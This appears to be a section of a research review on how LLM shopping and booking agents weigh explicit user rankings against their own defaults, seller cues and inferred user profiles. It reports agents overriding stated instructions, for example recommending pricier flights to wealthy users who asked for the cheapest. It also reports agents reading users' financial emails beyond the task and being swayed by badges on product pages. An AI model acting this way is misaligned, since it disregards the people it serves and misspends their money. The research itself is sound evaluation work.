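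Bayesian teaching improved Gemma's choices far more than any change to the prompt. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant recommended flights, sometimes wrongly. For comparison, they trained the same models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
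|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's imperfect guesses teach a model more than right answers do. In the first rounds, the right answer often depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn how to derive it. The Assistant always makes the guess that the evidence so far supports. Mistakes alone don't help, since Gemma reached only 45% after training on right answers with random errors mixed in.

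The training also carried over to hotels, which the researchers described by distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% without any training on hotels. With real products from a simulated web shop, it rose from 54% to 73%. After training, accuracy also no longer fell for unusual users. It had fallen by 10.46 points per unit of distance and now rose by 1.48 points, although the researchers measured that distance from the trained model's own expectations.

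In another version of the training, the researchers trained Gemma to state the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, without showing it any recommendations. The preferences Gemma stated then implied the right choice 79% of the time, but it made the right choice only 55% of the time. When they also trained it on recommendations, both figures were close to 80%. Learning to describe preferences improved Gemma's choices, but they were still less accurate than its descriptions, so applying preferences seems to be a partly separate skill.

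Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the same separation inside the models. They used linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from a model's internal activity what it has encoded about the user. They then scored the flights using these estimates and compared the scores with the model's choices.

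After Bayesian teaching, Gemma's choices were about as good as its internal estimates allowed. The version trained on right answers held more information about the user than it used in its choices. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred the Bayesian-taught version's internal estimates to it, its choices improved but were still worse than that version's, so both its estimates and its way of acting on them were poorer.

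The probes found no comparable estimates in untrained Gemma. Its answers about the user were still better than chance, so it may work out some of that information only when asked. The study used the models from the original experiment, so it explains the earlier results but doesn't show whether they hold for newer systems. Both studies trained and probed models that had to infer preferences, and neither tested whether Bayesian teaching helps a model follow a ranking that the user states outright.

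### Ranked lists and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, have been much better than other models at handling explicit preferences. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) gave seven models ranked lists of 10, 20 or 50 names and asked three kinds of question. In retrieval questions, the model names the person in a certain place on someone's list, such as the fourth. In comparison questions, it says which of two people someone prefers. In the third kind, which simulates offers, it compares a new partner with the current one and accepts or rejects the offer. The table gives each model's accuracy over all 900 questions.

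| Model | Trained to reason | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 52.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | No | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | Yes | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 96.2% |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | Yes | 96.9% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 98.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 99.7% |

DeepSeek-70B is a Llama model further trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its 36-point lead over Llama-3.3-70B is the best indication here of what reasoning training adds, because the other comparisons also involve differences in developer, size and age.

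The weaker models' scores probably understate how well they would handle "price before rating", because many of their errors came from long inputs and few travellers rank more than a handful of attributes. Input length affected these models more than the kind of question did. DeepSeek-8B, a smaller reasoning model, answered 82% of questions correctly with lists of 10 names and 48% with lists of 50.

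Small error rates matter when a task requires many comparisons. Finding the favourite among 50 options by comparing two at a time takes 49 comparisons. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 49 right only 61% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues saw errors accumulate this way when they asked models to pair up two groups so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Reasoning models usually managed this with 10 people on each side. With 50 on each side and random preferences, only Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded, in 8% of cases.

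Newer models can handle longer lists. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. When a complete list settled the answer, the models made essentially no retrieval or comparison errors with up to 100 items, but they began to fail at 200.

These results show that current models can read an explicit ranking and use it to compare two options. But the lists in both studies are mostly random, or shared by everyone on one side, and no one has a prior opinion about whether person W5 should prefer M8 to M7. The tests therefore resemble the control with dorin and mavel scores, in which the model has no strong default to overcome. They also omit the scoring step, because the lists rank the options themselves. When a user ranks price above rating, the model must work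 out what that implies for each hotel.

The 2026 study also covered cases in which the preferences don't settle the answer, which bears on how models might interpret a stated ranking. Suppose someone ranks four items *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from best to worst, and must choose between *a* and *d* together or *b* and *c* together. The ranking doesn't determine the choice, because the first pair contains both the best item and the worst. All four models nevertheless chose the option with the best item in almost every such case, even when that option was a single item and the alternative was a bundle of 20. Their answers rarely stated that this was an assumption.

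A model with that habit reads a ranking as a strict order. It would choose hotel A for the user who says "price before rating", while a model that weighs the two might choose C. No one has tested whether models that treat bundles this way also treat attributes this way. If they do, some current models may be more likely to follow a ranking too literally than to ignore it, at least when the ranking doesn't conflict with a familiar default.

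Hosseini and colleagues also found that a model's choice did not always match its written reasoning. They had other language models read the reasoning and judge which criterion the tested model was aiming for, then checked whether the chosen solution met it. It often did not, especially when the preferences contained ties or gaps. These were demanding criteria for assigning many people at once, so the mismatch should be smaller when choosing between two hotels.

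### Inconsistent trade-offs

Scoring is harder when a preference allows compromise, because the model has to decide how much of one attribute to give up for another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge these trade-offs consistently in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave a model a written description of what a user wants, derived the user's trade-offs in two ways, and compared the results.

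One way is to ask for the most that the user would pay for each room on its own. Suppose the model answers $120 for a room like hotel A's and $150 for one like hotel B's. At the listed prices of $90 and $140, the user would gain $30 from A and $10 from B, so A is better by $20. The other way is to show the model both offers and ask how much B's price would have to change for the user to be indifferent. A consistent model should answer that B has to become $20 cheaper. In general, the answer should be

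(value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

which here is 10 − 30 = −20. If the model answers instead that B could cost $15 more, the two methods favour different hotels.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation would not look like inconsistency. They tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of the user's preferences in each domain. No model was consistent overall. Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different figures in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons.

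The disagreement was largest for hotels, where the rooms differed only in rating and the offers combined three ratings with three prices. Even after the researchers chose the room values that best fitted all of a model's answers, the typical remaining error for Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was $104 to $109, about a fifth of the average price. For flights and apartments, the errors of all six models were between 1.6% and 6.1%, but the questions differed too much between domains for a fair comparison.

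Most of these disagreements would not change a booking. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in one comparison out of 48 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B, and in six for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest count. In those cases, the same user description would lead a booking agent to a different choice depending on whether its developer had it value rooms one at a time or in pairs.

Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they can't say which method is closer to what a user wants, or whether people would be more consistent. Their calculation also assumes that enough money can always make up for a worse room, which someone who puts rating strictly before price would reject. The inconsistencies matter most for rankings that a model treats as weights, because a strict order needs no exchange rate between dollars and rating points.

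### Explicit tastes in economic games

Experiments with economic games are older and simpler, but they come closer to testing contrary rankings because the choices involve familiar motives. In a dictator game, one player chooses how to divide money and the other must accept. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) told models what to care about before they played. The first draft used GPT-3, and a 2026 revision covers dozens of newer models. Models told to care only about equity chose equal divisions, those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and those told to be selfish kept the most for themselves.

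When the researchers ran the games without any instruction, some models chose the largest total, while others tended to be selfish. The instruction to be selfish therefore contradicted the defaults of some models and matched those of others, and models generally followed it. This is evidence that a short, explicit preference can override a default. However, all three motives are common in people, and economists have written about them at length.

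In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assigned GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one of four preferences: equality, self-interest, the highest joint income, or the highest income for the other player. Each model then chose between a division of income that fitted its assigned preference and one that fitted another. They ran three such games ten times each for every preference, so each score below is out of 30.

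| Assigned taste | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Self-interest | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Highest joint income | 12 | 29 | 29 |
| Highest income for the other player | 1 | 24 | 30 |

All three models followed the two most common tastes every time. GPT-3 followed the altruistic taste only once. A model that did not understand the instruction and guessed would have been right about half the time, or about 15 times, so something must have biased GPT-3 towards the wrong division. The researchers did not measure what the models chose without an assigned taste, so they can't show that this division was GPT-3's default.

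In the errors examined, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 went wrong at different steps. GPT-3 mixed up the amounts of money, which it never did when assigned a common preference. GPT-3.5 treated a higher joint income as if it meant a higher income for the other player, and so replaced the assigned preference with a more common one. That resembles heuristic substitution, though this interpretation relies on the model's own explanation of its choice.

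GPT-4 made one error in 60 games with the two less common preferences. Those games had only two options and four amounts of money, and the prompt specified exactly what to maximise. A model that books hotels has to apply a vaguer instruction to more options, and its training data contains far more about which hotels people like than about how they divide money with strangers.

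## Shopping choices: what models favour by default and when instructions override it

Kireyev measured the defaults of 28 models from eight developers with PriceBench, a set of 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels that cost from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half the choices offer two hotels and half offer three. The model must book one for a single night and answer with a letter. The prompt lists each hotel's price, review score, star rating and seven other attributes, but nothing about the traveller.

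### Putting a price on a review point

For the two-hotel tasks, Kireyev fitted a logit choice model to each language model's bookings. It resembles the formula for the invented test results, but it has a term for every attribute:

logit P(first hotel) = *c* + *b*<sub>price</sub> × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) + *b*<sub>review</sub> × (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>) + similar terms for the other attributes

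Here *p* is the price, *r* is the review score out of ten, and *c* captures any tendency to pick the hotel listed first. For most models, *b*<sub>price</sub> is negative and *b*<sub>review</sub> is positive.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, only proportional differences count. A 1% rise lowers the logit by the same amount for a $100 room as for an $800 room. Kireyev converts the coefficients to dollars at a reference price of $250:

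willingness to pay for one review point = (*b*<sub>review</sub> / |*b*<sub>price</sub>|) × $250

For Gemma 2 9B, the small model from the flight experiments, the coefficients on one subset of tasks were 1.56 and −5.56, which gives about $70 per point. Across all the two-hotel tasks, its figure was $68, the lowest of the 20 models with reliable estimates for both coefficients. The median was $269, and the highest was $1,071, for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. The formula gives a rate for small differences, so $1,071 per point is best read as about $107 for a tenth of a point.

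A model's size or developer does not predict where it falls in this range. Within one OpenAI family, the figure rises from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for the Mini version and $500 for Nano. More capable models chose more consistently but were no more likely to favour either price or quality. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

All 20 models valued each review point more highly than people do in published estimates, which reach about $61 a point in studies of real bookings. Kireyev suggests that models may overvalue quality because the money isn't theirs. But the human studies measured somewhat different things, and no one has given people the PriceBench tasks. If the gap is real, "price first" will contradict the defaults of models more often than those of human travel agents.

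### The same instruction, congruent and contrary

One PriceBench task offers a choice between the three-star voco Times Square South, with a review score of 8.0, for $148 and the four-star Kimpton Theta, with a score of 8.2, for $281. GPT-5.4 chooses the voco, and Phi-4 Mini chooses the Kimpton.

The coefficients show why. The Kimpton costs 1.9 times as much, and the logarithm of 1.9 is about 0.64. GPT-5.4 has a price coefficient of −7.02, so the higher price lowers the Kimpton's logit by 4.5. The model's willingness to pay of $107 implies a review coefficient of about 3.0, so the extra 0.2 review points add back only 0.6. For Phi-4 Mini, the two coefficients are roughly −0.80 and 3.25. The price lowers the logit by 0.51 and the reviews raise it by 0.65, so the Kimpton is slightly ahead even without counting the fourth star.

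If a user says "price before rating", the model should choose the voco. That ranking matches GPT-5.4's default and contradicts Phi-4 Mini's. "Rating before price" does the reverse, but it is a worse test here because a user who cares more about ratings might still refuse to pay $133 for an extra 0.2 points.

A default can also change with the format of the question. When Kireyev let Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before it answered, its willingness to pay fell from $1,020 to $147. Reasoning lowered the figure for all five models tested this way. On price and reviews alone, Phi-4 Mini's new coefficients favour the voco, so "price before rating" would then be congruent with this model's default too. A tester who measures the default with one-letter answers and the ranking with written reasoning could therefore mistake the effect of reasoning for obedience to the ranking.

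Five of the 28 models had no usable default. They chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, even after Kireyev swapped the order. All five are small open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B. If such a model books the cheaper hotel for a user who ranks price highest, the most likely explanation is that that hotel was listed first.

### Ratings first, then price

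Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials in a simulated web shop, using a system called ABxLab that edits product pages before an agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open and was told to add "the best product" to the cart. The products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category, with prices at most 50% apart and ratings at most 10 points apart out of 100. In some trials, the researchers added a nudge to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also made 50 choices each.

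The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product, for five of the 17 models and for people. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4* | 55.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4* |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 |
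| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4* | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 |
| People | 5.0* | 9.4* | not tested | 9.9 |

For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating added between 34 and 81 points. A lower price had less effect, but its effect grew sharply for most models when the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models use something like a hierarchy, with ratings first and price as the tie-breaker. This is close to what this report calls a strict order, with "rating before price" as the default. A user who ranks price above rating is therefore giving a contrary ranking whenever the cheaper product has the lower rating.

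The wording of the request and the small human sample may both exaggerate the pattern. An agent asked to find "the best product" has some reason to favour ratings over price, and a request for "a stapler" might have produced a different balance. Because the human sample was small, the finding that models react more strongly than people is better supported than any exact ratio.

### Limits, colours and brands

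*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on both hard constraints and looser priorities. The agents saw a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products and bought one. In the constraint tests, the user set a price limit (a fitness watch for up to $25 or toilet paper for up to $10), a colour (a pink mousepad or stapler) or a brand (of phone cover or toothpaste). Exactly one product met the constraint each time.

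In separate tests, the user stated no requirement, and the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. The table gives the failure rates for both kinds of test.

| Model | Budget | Colour | Brand | One product 1% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.0% | 13.5% | 0% | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 21.0% | 6.7% |
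| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

By 2025, models rarely broke an explicit limit. This is some evidence that instructions can override defaults, since few shoppers with no stated preference would buy a pink stapler. But a constraint is much easier to apply than a ranking. With a constraint, the model can check the products one at a time and stop at the one that qualifies. It never has to choose between acceptable products that are each worse in some respect. A ranking such as "price before rating" leaves all eight products available, including the one the model would have bought by default.

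The last two columns matter for strict rankings because a model can't put price strictly first if it overlooks small price differences. Some models' explanations described the products as identical, while others mentioned the cheaper one but dismissed it as a pricing error or preferred the "standard" price. The models had not been told to look for the lowest price, so these failures don't show what they would do if a user asked for it.

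### When the user states a priority

Three of the studies covered here measured a model's default and then stated a priority that often went against it. They come close to a direct test, but no study covered here gives a model an order such as "price before rating" and then scores only the choices in which that order contradicts the model's measured default.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a user ranking that contradicts a model's defaults. The researchers gave three models 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, which differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and extras such as access to a club lounge. When the models had no information about the user, Gemini-3.1-Pro's choices implied a value of HK$849 for club access and HK$439 for free cancellation. Both exceed the HK$400 steps in which prices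 varied, so its default was often the more expensive room.

The researchers then described the user as a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 95% of pairs. These two could have failed in more than 5% of the pairs where their default was the more expensive room, since the total includes pairs where the default was already the cheaper one. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the stated goal and how much from associations with students. Still, Gemini never reverted to a more expensive default, at least with two options and an instruction that put price above everything else.

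Allouah and colleagues tested a weaker instruction, adding only the sentence "The user is price sensitive" to the prompt. They randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, positions and badges, and estimated how much each affected the choice. The table compares the coefficients before and after the sentence was added. The last column, calculated from those coefficients, shows how large a price increase an extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating would offset.

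| Model | Price coefficient | Rating coefficient | Extra price for 0.1 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.76 → −5.64 | 5.79 → 2.07 | 39% → 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.75 → −9.24 | 9.05 → 4.35 | 68% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.04 → −6.61 | 5.97 → 1.45 | 34% → 2% |

One short sentence changed the trade-off by a factor of ten or more. The models still took ratings into account, so they reweighted the attributes rather than adopting a strict order.

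The remaining weight on ratings could affect a choice between hotel A ($90, rated 3.6) and hotel B ($140, rated 4.6). If the models applied the same weights to this pair, all three would choose B more than 99% of the time without the instruction. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 would still choose B about 40% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 56% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 19%. These figures are only illustrative, because the weights come from products such as toothpaste and staplers, and a full star is a larger gap than most in the experiment. Choosing B is also defensible for someone who is merely "price sensitive", but it would be an error for a user who had said "price before rating". Nobody has measured whether that wording would remove the remaining weight on ratings.

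The third study, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker response to instructions. Models chose among sellers offering the same product on Amazon. With no stated priority, GPT-4.1-Nano tended to favour high ratings and took the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to prioritise price, it took the cheapest offer 70% of the time. When they told it to prioritise delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

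GPT-4.1-Nano missed the cheapest offer in 30% of choices when told to buy it, but this figure understates how often the model fails when the instruction contradicts its default. In 48.4% of cases, it would have bought the cheapest offer without the instruction. If it still did so in those cases, all the failures fall among the other 51.6%, where the failure rate is 58%. Some of these failures may not be due to a preference for highly rated products. In Cherep and colleagues' experiments, being viewed first raised a product's chances with this small model by 89 points, while ratings and prices had no clear effect.

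An instruction can even push choices the wrong way. Kireyev told six models to book for a "value-conscious client", and all six then put a higher dollar value on reviews. Gemma 2 9B went from $70 to $215 a point, and GPT-5.4 Mini from $212 to $427. The increases for Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3 4B were too small to mean much. "Value-conscious" can mean looking for quality that justifies its price, so the models may have understood the phrase in a way that many travellers would accept, but a user who meant "cheap" would have got a more expensive room. The least ambiguous price instructions tested in these studies had the clearest effects.

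### Discounting what other people recommend

Cherep and colleagues gave six of their models an added sentence about the user's priorities. It described a user who valued highly rated products, one who did not "put much stock in what other customers think", one who trusted experts, or one who distrusted them. Users who discount ratings or distrust experts are unusual, and for models that favour ratings so strongly by default, an instruction to discount ratings contradicts the default in many choices.

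The models responded strongly. Price had more influence when the user discounted ratings, and ratings had more influence when the user discounted price. Cherep and colleagues describe the sentences as switches that reorganise a model's priorities, often at the expense of everything the user did not mention. This may be compatible with the gradual trade-offs in Allouah and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict. Under the "price sensitive" weights, half a star more would justify paying roughly 12% to 26% more. Cherep and colleagues' products differed by at most the equivalent of half a star, with price gaps of up to 50%, so price would decide many of the pairs and the trade-off could look like a switch.

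None of these users wanted a low rating, so the experiment tests reweighting but not reversal. The reported effects also average over all the pairs, including those where the cheaper product had the better rating and any sensible instruction would lead to the same choice. The effects show that the stated priority mattered a great deal, but not how often models reverted to their defaults.

### Seller cues under a stated priority

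A user's stated priority competes with cues on the page as well as with the model's defaults. When the user states no priority, these cues can have a large effect. In ABxLab, when two products had the same price and rating, a cue favouring one of them raised Claude Sonnet 4's chance of choosing it by 56 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o's by 62. The most effective cue was a line calling the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site.

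Users can largely switch these effects off. When the user said they did not trust experts' recommendations, the effect of an expert endorsement almost disappeared, and in a few cases it reversed. For a user who highly valued such recommendations, the endorsement determined nearly every choice.

Those instructions refer directly to the cue. Allouah and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary ranking, because their price-sensitive user did not mention badges. They showed products either as a shop page or as a plain text list, put an "Overall Pick" badge on one at random, and measured how much the badge multiplied the odds of a purchase, where 1 means no effect.

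| Model | Shop page, no priority | Shop page, price sensitive | Text list, no priority | Text list, price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.4 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

A stated concern for price removed most of the badge's influence. In a text list, the badge still made Gemini 2.5 Flash's odds of choosing a product 2.5 times as high. For a user who puts price strictly first, a badge should matter only when two products cost the same.

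List position also still affected choices, even though all the prompts in this comparison told the models to ignore it. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of buying the first product in the text list were about seven times its odds of buying the last, and still three times as high when the user was price sensitive. For GPT-4.1, the advantage of first place disappeared.

Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do this for one product at a time. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping, although most individual rewrites had no clear effect. The shopping models were given no user priorities, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good description can make a model depart from a user's ranking.

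### Past choices and the feel of a purchase

A user can also convey a preference without stating it. Reusens and colleagues showed models one or three earlier bookings in which the user had chosen the cheaper or the more expensive room. Three expensive choices multiplied the value the models placed on club access by 6.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, by 8.5 for GPT-4o and by about 10 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Three cheap choices generally lowered the models' valuations.

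A single example was less reliable. After one clear case of the user choosing the cheaper room, Llama and Gemini assigned a lower value to every feature, as expected, but GPT-4o assigned a higher value to every feature except the minibar. One booking is weak evidence of what a user wants, so the user would do better to state the preference.

Strong hints can also make a model go further than the user meant. The researchers described another user as a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. Combined with three expensive past choices, this made Gemini prefer higher prices for their own sake. Someone who doesn't need to save money has no reason to want a more expensive room if it is otherwise the same, so the model had apparently reversed its preference for lower prices when it should only have given price less weight.

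In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) used even subtler hints. They had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, from jam to chef's knives. Some prompts framed the purchase as functional, such as a routine replacement, and others as hedonic (for pleasure), such as a treat after a small reward. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product under the hedonic framing.

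Without any framing, the models' choices were much closer to those for pleasure purchases than to those for functional ones. The functional framing therefore accounted for most of the difference, by moving models away from a default that leaned towards premium products. However, none of these cues was a ranking, so a model that buys a premium knife as a routine replacement has not disobeyed the user.

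In the study, the framing changed choices most when the model was nearly undecided without it, and least when the model already had a clear favourite. If stated rankings work the same way, they will look effective in close cases and fail where the default is strong, so a test should include pairs of both kinds.

The framing also seems to have changed choices through a different mechanism from the one economists propose for people, in which a shopper in a practical mood cares more about price and less about quality. Sun and colleagues estimated both sensitivities for ten of the models and found both shifts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A model can thus move towards the cheaper product without giving price the extra weight a ranking requires. With written reasoning, all four Qwen 3 models they tested showed both shifts, but only for the cue that told the model what to focus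 on.

### Preferences for particular sources

Models also favour some shops, websites and publications over others, regardless of what they offer. Some of this is sensible, as when models tested by Khan and colleagues chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. These preferences become a problem when they outweigh what the user asked for.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, looked for such cases in real web searches. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Another language model, which could not see the source names, judged which of the user's requirements each search result met. To find which sources each model preferred, they first compared results that met the same requirements. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

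The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other did, plus one more. Among cases where the model selected exactly one item, it chose the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a source it preferred and the better item came from a source it avoided. It chose the worse item 19% of the time when it was neutral about both sources, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the preferred source and the worse one from the avoided source.

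This result is the clearest evidence that a default can override an explicit request, though the requests listed requirements without ranking them. It also suggests that the near-perfect scores on budgets, colours and brands may not hold in web searches, because in those tests only one product qualified and all the facts were on the screen. A short search extract may not mention a requirement, so a model may assume that a hotel on a trusted site has free cancellation. The judge could use only the title and the extract, so some choices it counted as worse may have been reasonable guesses.

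Telling a model to set such a preference aside does not always work. Khan and colleagues gave models three news articles on each of 3,855 events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked them to choose one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Allouah and colleagues' instruction to ignore position on the shop page likewise had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

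Khan and colleagues point out that their Amazon instructions were of a different kind. "Prioritise price" gives the model an attribute to compare, while "do not be biased" only names something to avoid. The second kind of instruction can work, as it did for the users who distrusted experts, but there the unwanted influence was a visible sentence on the page. A reputation learned in training may be harder for a model to discount.

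More specific help did reduce source preferences in Song and colleagues' study. A prompt that countered the model's preconceptions about sources worked, as did supplying the information missing from the search results, which left the model less to infer.

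## When the model's picture of the user outweighs what the user said

A model's default can also depend on who it takes the user to be. An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar or old chats can conclude from a few messages that the user is rich, elderly or ill. An *inferred profile* is whatever the model concludes about the user beyond what they said about the task. Training text contains plenty about what rich or elderly people usually buy, so the model associates the profile with likely preferences, which can compete with the preference the user stated.

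The logit formula for the invented test results needs one more term to represent this:

logit P(B) = *d* + *r* × *s* + *q* × *t*

Here *t* is +1 if the profile suggests a wealthy user, −1 if it suggests a poor one, and 0 if there is no profile, while *q* measures how much the profile matters. Hotel A is the right choice for a user who puts price first. With the earlier values of 1.64 for *d* and 1.84 for *r*, the model still picks hotel B for that user 45% of the time when it has no profile. If *q* is 0.5, it picks B 57% of the time for a wealthy user with the same ranking and 33% of the time for a poor one.

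A tester can measure *q* by keeping the request fixed and changing the profile. If the user has stated no priority, a large *q* may mean the model is serving them well, because the profile is the best evidence available. But *q* should make no difference once the user has given a ranking that settles the choice.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials of this kind of test on 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differ in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute has two possible values and every combination occurs once, so each of the 16 wealthy users has a poor counterpart who is otherwise identical.

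The users wanted a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a computer science PhD programme. In each domain the agent searched the same 200 options and recommended five, and the researchers recorded the average price of the five. Depending on the condition, the agent could also look up the user's profile or read their email, but the task didn't require this.

There were four kinds of request. For flights, they were "Find me a flight", "Find the cheapest", "Most comfortable" and "Under $200". None of them revealed the user's income.

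Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain where they produced enough valid answers. The table shows the difference in average flight price between wealthy and poor users for three of the models, averaged over the four requests.

| What the agent could read | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full profile | $107 | $198 | $177 |
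| The profile without finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| The profile without employment | $117 | $224 | $197 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |
| Any two emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The financial information drives the effect, since hiding it removes nearly all the difference and hiding the user's job does not. The agents could also work out a user's wealth from ordinary messages. One email about a tax filing mentioned $847,000 in capital gains in the wealthy version and $31,400 in wages in the poor one, under the same subject line. The effect was often larger when the agents read two emails than when they read all ten, perhaps because they went to the financial ones first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could read only two emails, it opened both financial ones in 97% of trials.

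Finding out that a user is rich does not necessarily change a model's recommendation. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, but the prices of the flights it recommended differed by only $13. Qwen3.5-9B looked up the user's finances in 95% of trials, and its prices differed by $138.

Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users is not an error when the user only says "Find me a flight", because a wealthy traveller may well want a better seat. But when the user said "Find the cheapest", Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations still averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

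The three models responded very differently to the same instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap of all 13 models when averaged over the four requests, but its gap almost disappeared when the user asked for the cheapest option. Gemini's gap on that request was, if anything, larger than its average. So the size of a profile's effect on a model's open-ended recommendations is a poor guide to whether the profile will outweigh a stated priority.

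Because each figure is an average of five recommendations, a gap of $20 could mean that one of the five cost $100 more for the wealthy user. An agent might list the cheapest flight first and add a more comfortable one as an alternative, which few users would mind. Gemini's gap is too large for that explanation, because even if wealthy and poor users got the same first flight, the other four would have to cost $260 more on average for the wealthy. The averages don't show how often the cheapest flight, at $91, came first or was missing.

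### What "cheapest" might mean for a wealthy user

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it infers the user can comfortably afford. On this reading, a $336 ticket is cheap for someone with $847,000 in capital gains. That would be a form of heuristic substitution, in which the model answers "what would be a cheap flight for a person like this?" instead of "which flight costs least?"

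The paper's best evidence is that a number reduces the gap more than a word does. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the capable models. This fits the explanation, because a dollar figure means the same for everyone. The results for the most comfortable flight fit too. That request raised prices for both groups but left a gap, as one would expect if models took it to mean "as comfortable as you can afford".

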